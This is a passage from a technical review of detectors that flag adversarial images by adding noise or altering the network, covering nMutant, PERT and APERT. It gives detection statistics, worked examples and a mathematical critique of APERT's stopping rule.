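The published pseudocode has a separate fault. It computes the ratio only when a label changes, so an image whose label never changed could never pass, yet the clean MNIST images passed without any label changes. The program that produced the results must therefore have differed from the pseudocode, and the reported numbers of copies are not a reliable guide to how many the SPRT needs at 5% error bounds. This mismatch does not affect the κ rates, which come from a separate experiment with a fixed 1,000 copies per image.

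### What nMutant detected

The table shows the CIFAR-10 results at μ = 1.04. The number of adversarial images varies because many attack attempts failed.

| Images | Number tested | Flagged | Average copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, correctly labelled | 500 | 1.8% | 24 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 379 | 56.4% | 36 |
| Fast gradient sign | 129 | 70.5% | 35 |
| JSMA | 299 | 74.6% | 37 |
| Mislabelled without an attack | 500 | 88% | 32 |

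Lowering μ to 1.01 roughly doubled the number of copies, to 80 for Carlini-Wagner images and 48 for clean ones, but hardly changed the detection rates. Having too few copies was therefore not the main reason for the missed detections.

The Carlini-Wagner images had an average label-change rate of 54%, well above the alarm level of about 25%, yet the detector missed 44% of them. If the missed images had rates below the alarm level, the flagged ones must have averaged at least 75%. The attack therefore seems to have produced some images whose label changed in most copies and many others that were about as stable as clean images.

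Carlini-Wagner images usually lie close to the boundary, so they should be easier to detect than fast gradient sign images. On MNIST at μ = 2, the method detected 94.7% of Carlini-Wagner images and 62.4% of fast gradient sign images. On CIFAR-10, it detected a larger share of the fast gradient sign images, perhaps because only 129 of the 500 attempts to create them succeeded. When an attack usually fails, the images that do succeed may only just cross the boundary.

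The low false alarm rate applies only to clean images that the network labelled correctly, because Wang and colleagues counted every mislabelled image as adversarial, even if nobody had altered it. If a classifier labelled 90% of clean images correctly, and the detector flagged 1.8% of those and 88% of the rest, the detector would flag about 10% of all clean images. Many of these alarms would be useful because the label was wrong, but they would not be evidence of an attack.

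### Altering the network instead of the image

A defender can also keep the image fixed and move the classifier's decision boundary. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, made slightly altered versions of the classifier and counted how many gave the image a different label. They reasoned that most attacks try to keep the adversarial change small, which leaves the image near the boundary. When the boundary shifts a little, such an image is more likely than a clean one to change label.

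Of the four ways they tried to alter a network, the most successful on CIFAR-10 was to pick neurons at random and reverse the sign of their weights. In the detection test, this affected 0.5% of the network's 7,914 neurons, or about 40. They kept an altered network only if it retained at least 90% of the original accuracy. On average, 5.05% of 500 such networks changed the label of a clean image, compared with 27.87% for fast gradient sign images, 33.95% for Carlini-Wagner images and 47.70% for DeepFool images.

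Using the SPRT to decide when to stop, this version detected 90.6% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10 with an average of 86.1 altered networks. It also flagged 26% of clean images, compared with about 2% for nMutant, so comparing their detection rates would be misleading. Replacing randomly chosen weights with random values detected 85.5% of adversarial images, with 20.7% false alarms. Raising the alarm level reduced both false alarms and the detection rate.

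AUROC allows a fairer comparison because it covers every alarm level. The table gives the figures for CIFAR-10.

| Images | Altering the image (nMutant) | Reversing neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 91.0% | 89.6% |
| JSMA | 87.5% | 97.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 83.9% | 92.6% |
| Attack made on a substitute network | 92.5% | 87.4% |
| Mislabelled without an attack | 91.5% | 91.9% |

Altering the network clearly worked better against JSMA and Carlini-Wagner, while altering the image worked better against adversarial images made on a substitute network.

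It took about 16 seconds to find one usable altered CIFAR-10 network by reversing neurons, but a defender can prepare a set of these networks in advance and reuse it for every image. Running an image through one network took less than a millisecond, and Wang and colleagues estimated that a decision would take less than a tenth of a second.

### How far random noise can reach

Neither study calculated how close to the boundary an image has to be for noise to reveal it. Huang, Wang and Wang (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Detection by Random Perturbations*, did so for Gaussian noise. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at an L2 distance d from the adversarial image. The detector adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to each pixel value. Only movement towards the boundary matters, and along any single direction the noise also has a standard deviation of σ, however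 many pixels the image has. The chance that one noisy copy crosses the boundary is therefore

q = 1 − Φ(d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The chance that at least one of m copies crosses is 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ, which is at least 63% if q is at least 1/m. With 50 copies, q has to be at least 2%, and this holds for distances up to about 2.05σ.

Huang and colleagues used σ = 0.05 on CIFAR-10, which gives a reach of about 0.10. The noise has a total L2 norm of about 0.05 × √3,072, or 2.8, so almost all of it goes in directions that do not lead to the boundary. Using 5,000 copies instead of 50 would extend the reach only from 2.05σ to about 3.5σ. Increasing σ extends the reach proportionally, but it also changes the labels of more clean images.

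The attacker's change δ moves a clean image across the boundary, so the resulting adversarial image is at most ‖δ‖₂ from the boundary. The calculation therefore covers every adversarial change with an L2 size of up to 0.10. In the experiment, the detection rate didn't start to fall until the changes reached about that size, and then it fell steadily.

The detector measures the relative change in the score of the class that the classifier originally chose for each of 50 noisy copies. It then summarises the 50 results by 17 quantiles, from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile, and passes these to a small classifier trained on clean and adversarial images. This uses more information than counting label changes, because a score can fall sharply without the label changing. However, unlike nMutant, the detector needs examples of attacks for training.

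On CIFAR-10, this detector had an AUROC of 95.7% against Carlini-Wagner, 98.4% against DeepFool and 92.8% against the basic iterative method (BIM), which is similar to PGD but starts from the clean image. On ImageNet, the AUROCs were 86.9%, 91.0% and 91.9%.

At a false alarm rate of 5%, the detector found 98.7% of the Carlini-Wagner images on CIFAR-10. Their average L2 change was 0.29, almost three times the calculated reach, but the detector probably still found them because they lay much closer to the boundary than to the original image. The result also depended on retraining the image classifier with noisy images so that clean images would keep their labels when noise was added. Without retraining, the detection rate was 77.1%. Retraining lowered accuracy on clean images by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

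The limits on the other attacks were also very low. In the tests of FGSM and BIM under an L-infinity limit on CIFAR-10, no pixel value could change by more than 0.001, about one thirtieth of the usual 8/255. The detection rates of 98.5% and 91.2% are therefore weak evidence of how the detector would perform against attacks of the usual size.

Huang and colleagues also tried four attacks that took the detector into account. One made the adversarial change larger, and the detection rate fell as they had calculated it would. Another raised the classifier's average confidence in the wrong label for Carlini-Wagner images from 73% to 97%. A detector trained on BIM images then found 83.7% of these images, down from 95%.

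The third attack averaged its gradients over many noisy copies to find a change that would keep working under noise. The results were mixed, although Huang and colleagues considered this approach ineffective. The detection rate rose from 91.2% to 96.7% for BIM on CIFAR-10, but fell from 99.6% to 94.0% for BIM on MNIST and from 99.8% to 94.4% for DeepFool on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the limit of 0.001 per pixel value may have left little room for a noise-resistant change.

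The last attack included the detector's score in its loss function, and the detector still found 95.6% of the adversarial images. Huang and colleagues ran this attack only on MNIST and had to estimate the detector's gradient by changing one pixel at a time. The detector's randomness made these estimates unreliable, so the attack may have failed because it could not find changes that would evade the detector, even if such changes existed.

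### Measuring the distance to the boundary directly

More recent experiments support the idea that many attacks stop just past the boundary. Morimoto and colleagues attacked adversarial images a second time, without knowing the correct label, and stopped as soon as the label changed. The size of this second change shows roughly how far the image had been from the boundary. On CIFAR-10, with DeepFool as the second attack, the average L2 sizes were:

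| First attack | Size of the first change | Size of the second change |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.157 | 0.0003 |
| BIM | 0.270 | 0.0005 |
| DeepFool | 0.196 | 0.0030 |
| Fast gradient sign | 1.139 | 0.0032 |

The second change was at most about one sixty-fifth as large as the first. Even the fast gradient sign images lay close to the boundary, although a fixed step should carry many images well past it. Morimoto and colleagues used the default settings of Foolbox, the attack library that Yadav and colleagues also used, and with these settings the software presumably searched for the smallest step that changed the label. If so, a detector can appear to handle the fast gradient sign method well only because the software kept the pixel changes unusually small.

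The new label was correct for more than 90% of the images in every untargeted test, including tests of attacks that use no gradients. It was correct less often when the attacker had aimed for a label that the classifier rated unlikely. For CIFAR-10 images that the fast gradient sign method had pushed toward the classifier's fifth most likely label, the second attack recovered the correct label only about 12% of the time.

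For comparison, Morimoto and colleagues added random noise to 25 copies of each adversarial image and took the most common label. On ImageNet, noise with an L2 size of 1 recovered the correct label for 97.3% of DeepFool images and 88.6% of Carlini-Wagner images. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 69.6% and 81.8%. For Carlini-Wagner images on CIFAR-10, success fell to 13.8% when the noise was 100 times weaker, because it rarely moved copies as far as the decision boundary, and to 14.9% when it was ten times stronger, because it scattered copies into other classes.

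The high success rates are surprising if the boundary is flat. Random noise would then move at most half the copies of an adversarial image across it, and a majority vote should restore the correct label no more than about half the time. Morimoto and colleagues concluded that the region with the wrong label must often bulge into the region with the correct one, so that the correct label surrounds the image on most sides. Wang and colleagues had originally described adversarial images in a similar way, as exceptions among correctly labelled points. Closeness to the boundary and the shape of the boundary may both contribute to the label changes that nMutant counts.

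### Newer detectors based on instability

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) applied a noise test to chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of the retina. The networks had only two classes, healthy and diseased. The detector adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to eight copies of an image and takes the median change in the network's output. It raises an alarm if this median exceeds twice the standard deviation found for clean images. Averaged over three networks, three image collections and four attacks, it detected 94.8% of adversarial images, with a false alarm rate of 3.0%.

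The test favoured the detector. The iterative attacks stopped as soon as the label changed, which left each image at the decision boundary. The average also excluded failed attacks and scans that the network had already mislabelled. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska argued that a noise-resistant attack would be difficult to make, but did not try to make one. The best noise level also depended on the attack. It was 0.01 for DeepFool, which makes smaller changes, and higher for most other combinations of attack and network.

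A detector can also cover part of the image instead of adding noise. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable*, slid a dark square across each CIFAR-10 image and recorded the classifier's probabilities at every position. They computed the entropy of each set of probabilities, −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ, and averaged it over all positions. The entropy is 0 if the classifier gives one class a probability of 1, and 1 if it splits the probability evenly between two classes. Adversarial images had higher averages than clean ones. The detector's accuracy varied widely, from above 62% in most tests to 96.5% in the best one. Guessing would be right about half the time on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. The average entropy also rises for a clean image that is hard to classify, even if covering parts of it doesn't change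 the probabilities.

### Adversarial images that are more stable than clean ones

Adversarial images are not always more sensitive to noise. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, found the opposite for PGD attacks on CLIP. They measured how far noise moved the image's embedding, the list of numbers with which CLIP represents the image:

τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖,

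where f(x) is the embedding and n is random noise. When the noise changed each pixel value by at most 1/255 or 4/255, the embeddings of adversarial images moved less than those of clean images. Only stronger noise moved them substantially. Xing and colleagues called this "false stability".

This is probably because PGD does not stop at the boundary and can move an image into a region where small changes have little effect. The measurement also differs from nMutant's, because an embedding can move without changing the label. The result still points to a serious problem for noise-based detection, since a detector that treats instability as suspicious could pass these adversarial images and flag clean ones.

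Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *FPT-Noise* that weak noise alone did not reliably separate adversarial images from clean ones, especially in datasets with fine distinctions between classes. They measured how far an image's embedding moved under noise of up to 32/255, subtracted how far it moved under noise of up to 4/255, and divided the difference by the size of the original embedding. This ratio tended to be larger for adversarial images, because their embeddings barely moved under the weak noise but moved far under the strong noise. They treat an image as adversarial when the ratio exceeds a threshold, and then add more noise to try to restore the correct label.

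## PERT: adding noise to the minor components and checking the label

PERT adds random noise to an image only along the minor principal components and raises an alarm if the label changes. Yadav, Mundra, Modpur, Chattopadhyay and Kar, of the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, published it in July 2020. Their paper extends a workshop paper that four of them wrote for a 2020 meeting on autonomous mobile systems.

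PERT is meant for autonomous and cyber-physical systems, where a computer controls a machine such as a car partly by classifying camera images. The attacker is assumed to alter some or all of the pixel values before the image reaches the classifier. These systems have to act on each image quickly, and each extra time a detector runs the classifier adds delay.

### The algorithm

The defender first runs PCA once on clean images, which needs neither labels nor adversarial images. PERT then checks each incoming image as follows:

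1. Run the classifier on the image and note the label.
2. Compute the image's position, or coefficient, along each principal component.
3. Add a separate random number to each of the last C coefficients. The numbers come from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero.
4. Convert the coefficients back into pixels, which gives a noisy copy of the image.
5. Run the classifier on the copy. If the label differs from the one in step 1, flag the image as adversarial and stop.
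6. Otherwise, go back to step 3 and make a new copy from the original image. After T copies without a label change, pass the image as clean.

If p₁ to p_M are the components and ε is the random number added to each of the last C coefficients, the noisy copy is

x′ = x + ε_{M−C+1} p_{M−C+1} + … + ε_M p_M.

The image's own coefficients have dropped out, so steps 2 to 4 amount to adding a noise pattern to the image. A defender could generate such patterns in advance instead of converting every image into components and back.

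The random numbers all have the same standard deviation, σ, regardless of how much natural images vary along each component. The noise therefore has a typical L2 norm of σ√C.

### A worked example

In a simplified example, an image has only two coefficients, u along the main component and v along the minor one. The classifier assigns it to class 1 if u + 4v exceeds 2, and to class 0 otherwise. PERT adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to v and leaves u unchanged.

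A clean image at (1, 0.05) has a score of 1.2 and belongs to class 0. With u fixed at 1, the label switches at v = 0.25, so the noise would have to raise v by 0.20, or four standard deviations. This happens about three times in 100,000 tries.

Now suppose an attacker raises v to 0.27. The score becomes 2.08 and the label changes to class 1. The noise only has to lower v by 0.02, or 0.4 standard deviations, to change it back, which happens with probability 0.34 for each copy. At least one of ten copies changes label with probability 1 − (1 − 0.34)¹⁰, or about 98.5%.

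The attacker can also go further, to (1, 0.40), where the boundary is three standard deviations away and ten copies reveal the attack only about 1.3% of the time. The table gives the probability of an alarm for different distances to the boundary and values of T.

| Image (u, v) | Distance to the boundary in v | Label change per copy | Alarm, T = 5 | Alarm, T = 10 | Alarm, T = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
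| (1, 0.27), adversarial | 0.02 | 34% | 88% | 98.5% | over 99.9% |
| (1, 0.30), adversarial | 0.05 | 16% | 58% | 82% | 99% |
| (1, 0.35), adversarial | 0.10 | 2.3% | 11% | 21% | 44% |
| (1, 0.40), adversarial | 0.15 | 0.13% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| (1, 0.05), clean | 0.20 | 0.003% | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.08% |

The attacker who stops at 0.27 has changed v by 0.22, and the one who continues to 0.40 has changed it by 0.35. The second change is about 1.6 times as large, and it lowers the detection rate at T = 10 from 98.5% to 1.3%. More copies help most at intermediate distances and do little for an image far past the boundary.

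### What T and C control

Yadav and colleagues tried values from 5 to 25 for T, the maximum number of noisy copies. A higher T can only increase the number of alarms, both true and false, because each extra copy is another chance for the label to change. It also takes more time, mostly on clean images, because PERT must classify all T copies before passing an image. When an image lies just past the boundary, PERT often stops after one or two copies.

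PERT raises an alarm after a single label change, whereas nMutant uses how often the label changes. PERT therefore works only if noise very rarely changes the labels of clean images. If every copy of a clean image had a 0.1% chance of changing label, the false alarm rate at T = 25 would be 2.5%, and with a 1% chance it would be 22%. The false alarm rate can never be lower than the average label-change rate for clean images, so PERT could not use noise like nMutant's, which changed the labels of clean CIFAR-10 images in up to about 24% of copies.

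C is the number of components that receive noise, counting back from the last. Yadav and colleagues tried values of 500, 1,000 and 1,500 on CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert (2024) found in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that the last 1,024 components together account for only 0.02% of the variance, so C = 1,000 confines the noise to directions in which ordinary CIFAR-10 images barely differ.

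These directions still carry some information about the label. Prach and Lampert projected the images onto the last 1,024 components, converted them back to pixels and trained an ordinary network on the result. It labelled about 39% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Removing the first 512 components left the images with about 2% of the variance, and a network trained on them reached about 85%. The first 16 components hold about 72% of the variance, but a network trained on those alone reached about 43%.

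Noise along a component with small variance can therefore still change the label. Yadav and colleagues expected an intermediate value of C to work best, because adding noise along more components makes a copy more likely to cross the boundary but also begins to disturb the components that matter most to the picture's content.

### The missing noise level

Yadav and colleagues do not state the standard deviation of the noise, σ, in their paper. It has at least as much influence as C and T, because every distance in the worked example matters only relative to σ. If σ were doubled to 0.10, the image at (1, 0.40) would be 1.5 standard deviations from the boundary instead of three, and ten copies would reveal it about half the time. The clean image would then cause a false alarm about 20% of the time.

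A rough calculation shows that the plausible values span a wide range. CIFAR-10 pixel values, scaled from 0 to 1, have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the total variance over 3,072 values is about 192. The last 1,024 components account for 0.02% of that variance, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.006 along each. With C = 1,000 and σ = 0.006, the noise would have an L2 size of about 0.19, close to the average Carlini-Wagner change of 0.169 on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. With σ = 0.05, it would be about 1.6, nearly as large as changing every pixel value by 8/255.

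With the first setting, even a whitening detector could not tell the copies from ordinary photographs. The second would add fine grain about eight times as strong as the natural variation. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to take σ from the code that Yadav and colleagues released, or tune it again on clean images.

### Whether adversarial changes lie in the minor components

PERT is based on the premises that attackers make most of their changes in the minor components and that adversarial images lie close to a decision boundary.

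The first premise comes from the whitening detector of Hendrycks and Gimpel, who found an "abnormal emphasis" on the low-ranked components in adversarial images. The emphasis is abnormal only relative to how little clean images vary in those components.

There is a good argument for the first premise when the classifier is linear. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017) points out that a component with little variance needs a large weight to influence the output as much as a component with more variance. The most efficient attack on a linear classifier changes the image in proportion to the weights, so the largest changes are along the components with the largest weights.

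In the worked example, the weights are 1 and 4, so the shortest route from the clean image to the boundary raises u by 0.047 and v by 0.188. About 94% of the squared L2 size of that change is in v, the minor component.

*Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) adds evidence from neural networks. The experimenters built hidden signals by projecting CIFAR-100 images onto the last principal components of the training data, then planted vulnerabilities to those signals in five networks. They concluded that low-variance components are sufficient for such vulnerabilities to exist. This shows that an attack can work through the minor components, but because these vulnerabilities were planted, an attack on an ordinary network may not rely on those components.

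Measurements of ordinary attacks only partly support the premise. On the twelve networks in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, the middle components received the largest share of the change per component. Gupta, Chattopadhyay and Yadav (2021), two of whom had also worked on PERT, cited evidence in *Compressive Sensing Based Adaptive Defence Against Adversarial Images* that attacks limited to low frequencies are more effective and work better across different networks. They designed their new defence to handle changes at both low and high frequencies.

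The answer also depends on how the classifier was trained. According to *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness* (2020), ordinarily trained networks are sensitive to the higher-rank parts of an image, which are mostly fine detail, while adversarial training shifts networks towards the low-rank parts. Prach and Lampert's results suggest that this happens because variation in the last components is so small that an attacker can easily overwrite it, so a network that has to withstand attacks cannot rely on it.

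### What the label check needs

PERT does not measure where the adversarial change lies, so it can work even if the first premise is false. Suppose the attacker in the worked example leaves v at 0.05 and raises u from 1 to 1.88. The minor component is unchanged, so a whitening detector that looked only at v could not detect the attack. But the score is again 2.08, and lowering v by 0.02 again restores the correct label. With ten copies, PERT flags this image about 98.5% of the time, as it did when the attacker changed v.

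The check does need the second premise, that the image lies near a boundary. This premise is false when the attacker moves the image deeper into the wrong class, as at (1, 0.40).

PERT also needs the classifier to respond to the minor components. If the classifier's only rule were that u must exceed 2, noise in v could never change the label, even for an image at u = 2.001. Real networks probably do respond to these components, since Prach and Lampert could train one on the last 1,024 alone.

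Salvatore and colleagues offer further evidence that a minor direction in photographs is not necessarily minor for the network. They compared the main principal components of natural images with the main directions of the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. For ordinary networks, the two overlapped no more than chance would predict. The overlap was only slightly greater for the most robust networks.

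### Minor-component noise and plain pixel noise

If adversarial changes need not lie in the minor components, it is unclear why the noise should be confined to them. Adding Gaussian noise to every pixel would be simpler because it needs no PCA. Yadav and colleagues report no comparison of the two at equal strength, but a short calculation shows what the result would depend on.

Assume the boundary near the image is flat and lies at an L2 distance d. Let s² be the fraction of the squared length of the direction towards the boundary that lies in the last C components. Only this part of the direction matters to PERT's noise, so the chance that one copy crosses is

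q = 1 − Φ(d / (sσ)),

where Φ is again the normal distribution function. For plain pixel noise, Huang and colleagues' formula has the noise's standard deviation in place of sσ. To give plain noise the same L2 size as PERT's, its standard deviation has to be σ√(C/M), because it spreads over all M components. PERT's noise is therefore more likely to cross the boundary if

s² > C/M.

With C = 1,000 and M = 3,072, PERT has the advantage over plain noise only if the last 1,000 components contain more than about 33% of the squared length. In the worked example, s² is 94% and C/M is 50%, so PERT's noise changes the label more often than plain noise of the same size, in 34% of copies of the image at (1, 0.27) rather than 29%.

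On real networks the advantage may disappear or reverse. If the direction to the boundary were spread evenly over the components, the two kinds of noise would be equally effective. In the twelve networks above, the last components each seem to contribute less than an even share, in which case plain noise would cross the boundary more often. Plain noise would probably have an even larger advantage on an adversarially trained network.

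Crossing the boundary more often doesn't by itself improve detection, because noise can push clean images across a boundary too. If s is about the same around clean and adversarial images, a defender using plain noise can adjust the noise strength to match PERT's detection rate and will get the same false alarm rate. Restricting the noise improves the trade-off only if the minor components affect the label more near adversarial images than near clean ones, or if the boundary is curved in a way that has the same effect.

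PERT's results support adding noise and checking the label, but they do not show how much the PCA contributes. An experiment could settle this by adding noise of equal L2 size to the same images in three ways: along the last 1,000 components, along 1,000 randomly chosen components, and along all 3,072. A fair test would compare the three detection rates at the same false alarm rate.

### Disturbing the minor components instead of discarding them

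Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal's defence discards the minor components instead of adding noise to them, so changes there have no effect. According to *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, the aim is to gain a good deal of robustness for a small loss of accuracy. If the defence works, the classifier gives the right label and no alarm is needed.

PERT adds noise to the minor components only in copies of the image, leaving the original unchanged. It raises an alarm instead of correcting the label, and an image that passes keeps the label the classifier gave it. The defender can use the existing classifier without changing or retraining it.

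In the worked example, the two approaches fail on different images. Suppose we discard the minor component by setting v to its average over the training images, 0.05. The adversarial image at (1, 0.40), which PERT would almost certainly miss, then returns to (1, 0.05) and gets its correct label back. PERT would almost certainly flag the image at (1.88, 0.05), but discarding the minor component leaves that image unchanged, with the wrong label. Discarding components protects against changes of any size in those components, while PERT can detect changes in any component if they leave the image near the boundary.

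Attackers can exploit weaknesses in both discarding components and PERT. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, discarding components did not make a convolutional network any more robust. Against PERT, an attacker can push the image further past the decision boundary.

Discarding components can also remove useful information. Prach and Lampert got 85% accuracy without the first 512 components, so the rest can contain a lot of it, although a classifier may get some of the same information from the components it keeps. PERT avoids this loss on images that it passes, but it causes false alarms and requires extra runs of the classifier.

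### What "agnostic" means

Yadav and colleagues describe their method as agnostic to the attacker and the classifier. For the attacker, this means that no step in PERT is specific to one attack and that the PCA uses only clean images. This is desirable because, as Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina (2022) explain in *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, most detectors learn to separate clean images from examples of known attacks, which biases them towards those attacks, while a real attacker may use a new one.

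PERT may still detect some attacks better than others. As in the worked example, detection rates can differ greatly between an attack that stops at the boundary and one that continues past it. A defender who picks C, T and σ because they work well against four known attacks has also tuned the detector to those attacks, even without training it on them. Yadav and colleagues tested four attacks that have full access to the classifier and left attacks without such access for later work.

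PERT is "agnostic" to the classifier in that it needs only the classifier's labels, so it can work with any image classifier without retraining it or reading its internal values. Its detection and false alarm rates still depend on how far images are from the classifier's decision boundary and how sensitive the network is to the minor components.

The experiments used only one network, which came from a public contest in attacking CIFAR-10 classifiers that Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) describe in *cifar10 challenge*. The contest's code includes both an ordinarily trained and an adversarially trained version of the network. In describing their experiments, Yadav and colleagues do not specify which version they used.

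The difference could be large. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, 20 steps of PGD left one of the contest's adversarially trained networks with 47.04% accuracy, so the attack often failed. The images that did fool the network may have ended closer to the boundary than they would on an ordinary network, which would make them easier for PERT to detect.

Using PERT on another kind of image also requires a new PCA and new settings. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so its full covariance matrix has about 23 billion entries, compared with 9.4 million for CIFAR-10. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* argues that the proportion of directions with very little variance grows with resolution. A defender would therefore have many more minor components to choose from, and the CIFAR-10 experiments give no rule for how many should receive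 noise.

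## APERT: deciding after each perturbation whether to stop

PERT has to classify all T noisy copies of an image before it can pass the image as clean. But if the first copy leaves the classifier's probabilities almost unchanged, the remaining copies will probably not change the label either. APERT, the adaptive version of PERT, therefore decides after every copy whether to flag the image, pass it or make another copy. It needs the classifier's probability for every class to do this, whereas PERT needs only the label.

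### Few copies, with limits on both errors

Let N be the number of noisy copies that the detector makes of an image. APERT's aim is to

minimise E[N], subject to P(alarm | clean image) ≤ α and P(no alarm | adversarial image) ≤ β.

E[N] is the average of N over images and noise, and the defender chooses the limits α and β. Yadav and colleagues describe N as a random number. It is random because the noise affects when the test stops, not because the detector draws it in advance.

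Wald's SPRT, which nMutant uses, solves a very similar problem exactly. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives the theorem that any other test with both error rates at least as low needs at least as many observations on average. This holds under both hypotheses, so a designer cannot use fewer copies on clean images by using more on adversarial ones.

The theorem assumes that the designer knows how probable each observation is under each hypothesis. Nobody has a formula for how a network's output probabilities respond to noise on clean and adversarial photographs. Yadav and colleagues therefore kept the SPRT's running ratio and two thresholds, but replaced the probabilities in the ratio with a measured quantity and learned the thresholds from examples.

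### The stopping rule

Yadav and colleagues call the routine for a single image the sequential ratio test. It works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the image and keep the list y of its K class probabilities.
2. Make a noisy copy as in PERT, run the classifier on it and keep the new list y′.
3. Measure how far the probabilities moved: q = ‖y − y′‖₂ / K.
4. If the switch Q is set to 1 and the label has changed, flag the image and stop.
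5. Multiply the running ratio R, which starts at 1, by q/(1 − q). If R is now below the lower threshold A, pass the image as clean. If R is above the upper threshold B, flag it as adversarial.
6. Otherwise, go back to step 2. If R is still between the thresholds after T copies, pass the image as clean.

With Q = 0, the detector skips step 4 and relies on the thresholds alone. After j copies, the ratio is

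R = q₁q₂…qⱼ / [(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qⱼ)].

Each q in this formula is a scaled distance, and Yadav and colleagues point out that it cannot be interpreted as a probability. The formula would make sense if each q were the probability, judged from one copy and starting from even odds, that the image is adversarial. Then q/(1 − q) would be the odds, and multiplying the odds would combine the evidence from separate copies.

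APERT uses the 2-norm because it worked better than the 1-norm, which adds up the absolute changes. It may have worked better because it gives a larger distance when probability moves to a single class than when it spreads over several. If 0.4 of the probability moves from cat to dog, the 2-norm distance is 0.57. If the same 0.4 spreads evenly over eight other classes, the distance is 0.42. The 1-norm gives 0.8 in both cases. When an image is near the boundary between two classes, probability should mostly move between those two.

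### Two worked cases

Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier gives an image a probability of 0.9 for cat, 0.1 for dog and zero for the other eight classes. Take A = 0.00001 and B = 0.04 as illustrative thresholds.

In one case, the noise changes the two probabilities to (0.6, 0.4). Each has moved by 0.3, so the distance is √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.424. Dividing by ten, the number of classes, gives q = 0.0424, and R = 0.0424/0.9576 = 0.044. This is above B, so APERT flags the image after one copy, even though the label is still "cat".

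In the other case, the noise changes the probabilities only to (0.88, 0.12). The distance is 0.028, so q is 0.0028 and R is also about 0.0028. This is between the thresholds, so APERT makes a second copy. If the probabilities move by the same amount again, R falls to 0.0028 × 0.0028, or about 0.000008. This is below A, so APERT passes the image as clean after two copies.

### A ratio that can only fall

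The rule gives a sensible answer in both cases, but it has a problem when the probabilities move from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.75, 0.25) in every copy. Each copy multiplies R by 0.0217, so R falls to 0.0217 after the first copy, 0.00047 after the second, just over 0.00001 after the third and 0.0000002 after the fourth, when APERT passes the image. The classifier lost a good deal of confidence in all four copies, but the rule counted each loss as further evidence that the image was clean.

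This happens because q is always small. The distance between two lists of probabilities is at most √2, or about 1.414, when the classifier is certain of one class before the noise and of another after it. With K = 10, q is therefore at most 0.141 and the factor q/(1 − q) is at most 0.165, so every copy shrinks R to less than a sixth of its previous value.

In an SPRT, evidence for one hypothesis raises the ratio and evidence for the other lowers it. For APERT's ratio to rise, q would have to exceed 0.5, which is possible only if the classifier has two classes. With three classes, q cannot exceed 0.471. Using the 1-norm would not help on CIFAR-10, because q could then be at most 0.2 and the factor at most 0.25.

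R can therefore cross B only on the first copy. If it is at or below B after that, it can never rise above B later. With Q = 0 and ten classes, the rule amounts to a test of a single noisy copy, which flags the image if

‖y − y′‖₂ > K × B / (1 + B).

For B = 0.04, the limit is 0.385. Any further copies only delay the decision to pass the image.

The order of the copies also matters more than it should. If the first copy moves the probabilities to (0.6, 0.4), APERT raises an alarm. If the same copy comes second, after one that moves the probabilities to (0.88, 0.12), R is 0.0028 × 0.044, or about 0.00013, so APERT continues, and no later copy can cause an alarm through the thresholds.

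Dividing by K also makes the thresholds depend on the number of classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the factor is never larger than about 0.0014, so the detector would never raise an alarm with the B of 0.04 that worked on CIFAR-10. A defender would have to learn new thresholds even if the two networks responded to noise in the same way.

### What the label switch adds

The thresholds can also miss a change of label. Suppose an attacker has stopped just past the boundary, where the classifier gives 0.51 for the wrong class and 0.49 for the right one. If the noise swaps the two probabilities, the label changes, but each probability has moved by only 0.02. This is the same q as in the earlier case that APERT passed after two copies. With Q = 0, APERT would pass this image as clean after two such copies, although PERT would have flagged it after the first.

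Setting Q = 1 corrects this, because any label change then raises an alarm immediately, whatever the value of R. APERT can then also detect an attack from later copies. This makes it essentially PERT with two shortcuts. It raises an alarm without a label change if the first copy moves the probabilities far enough, and it passes an image early if they barely move.

Passing an image early makes the detector more likely to miss an adversarial one. In the worked example for PERT, the detector caught the adversarial image at (1, 0.30) 82% of the time with ten copies, but would catch it only 29% of the time if it stopped after two. The B threshold can prevent some of these misses, because noise that can change a label often also moves the probabilities noticeably. How many it prevents depends on how steeply the classifier's probabilities change near the boundary.

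### Why Wald's error bounds do not apply

For a true SPRT with A below 1 and B above 1, *The sequential probability ratio test* proves that the false alarm rate is at most 1/B and the missed-detection rate is at most A. With APERT's illustrative thresholds, the first bound is 1/0.04 = 25, or 2,500%, which places no limit on the false alarm rate. The second would limit missed detections to 0.001%, but in Yadav and colleagues' tests with Q = 0, APERT missed more than 15% of the images from each attack.

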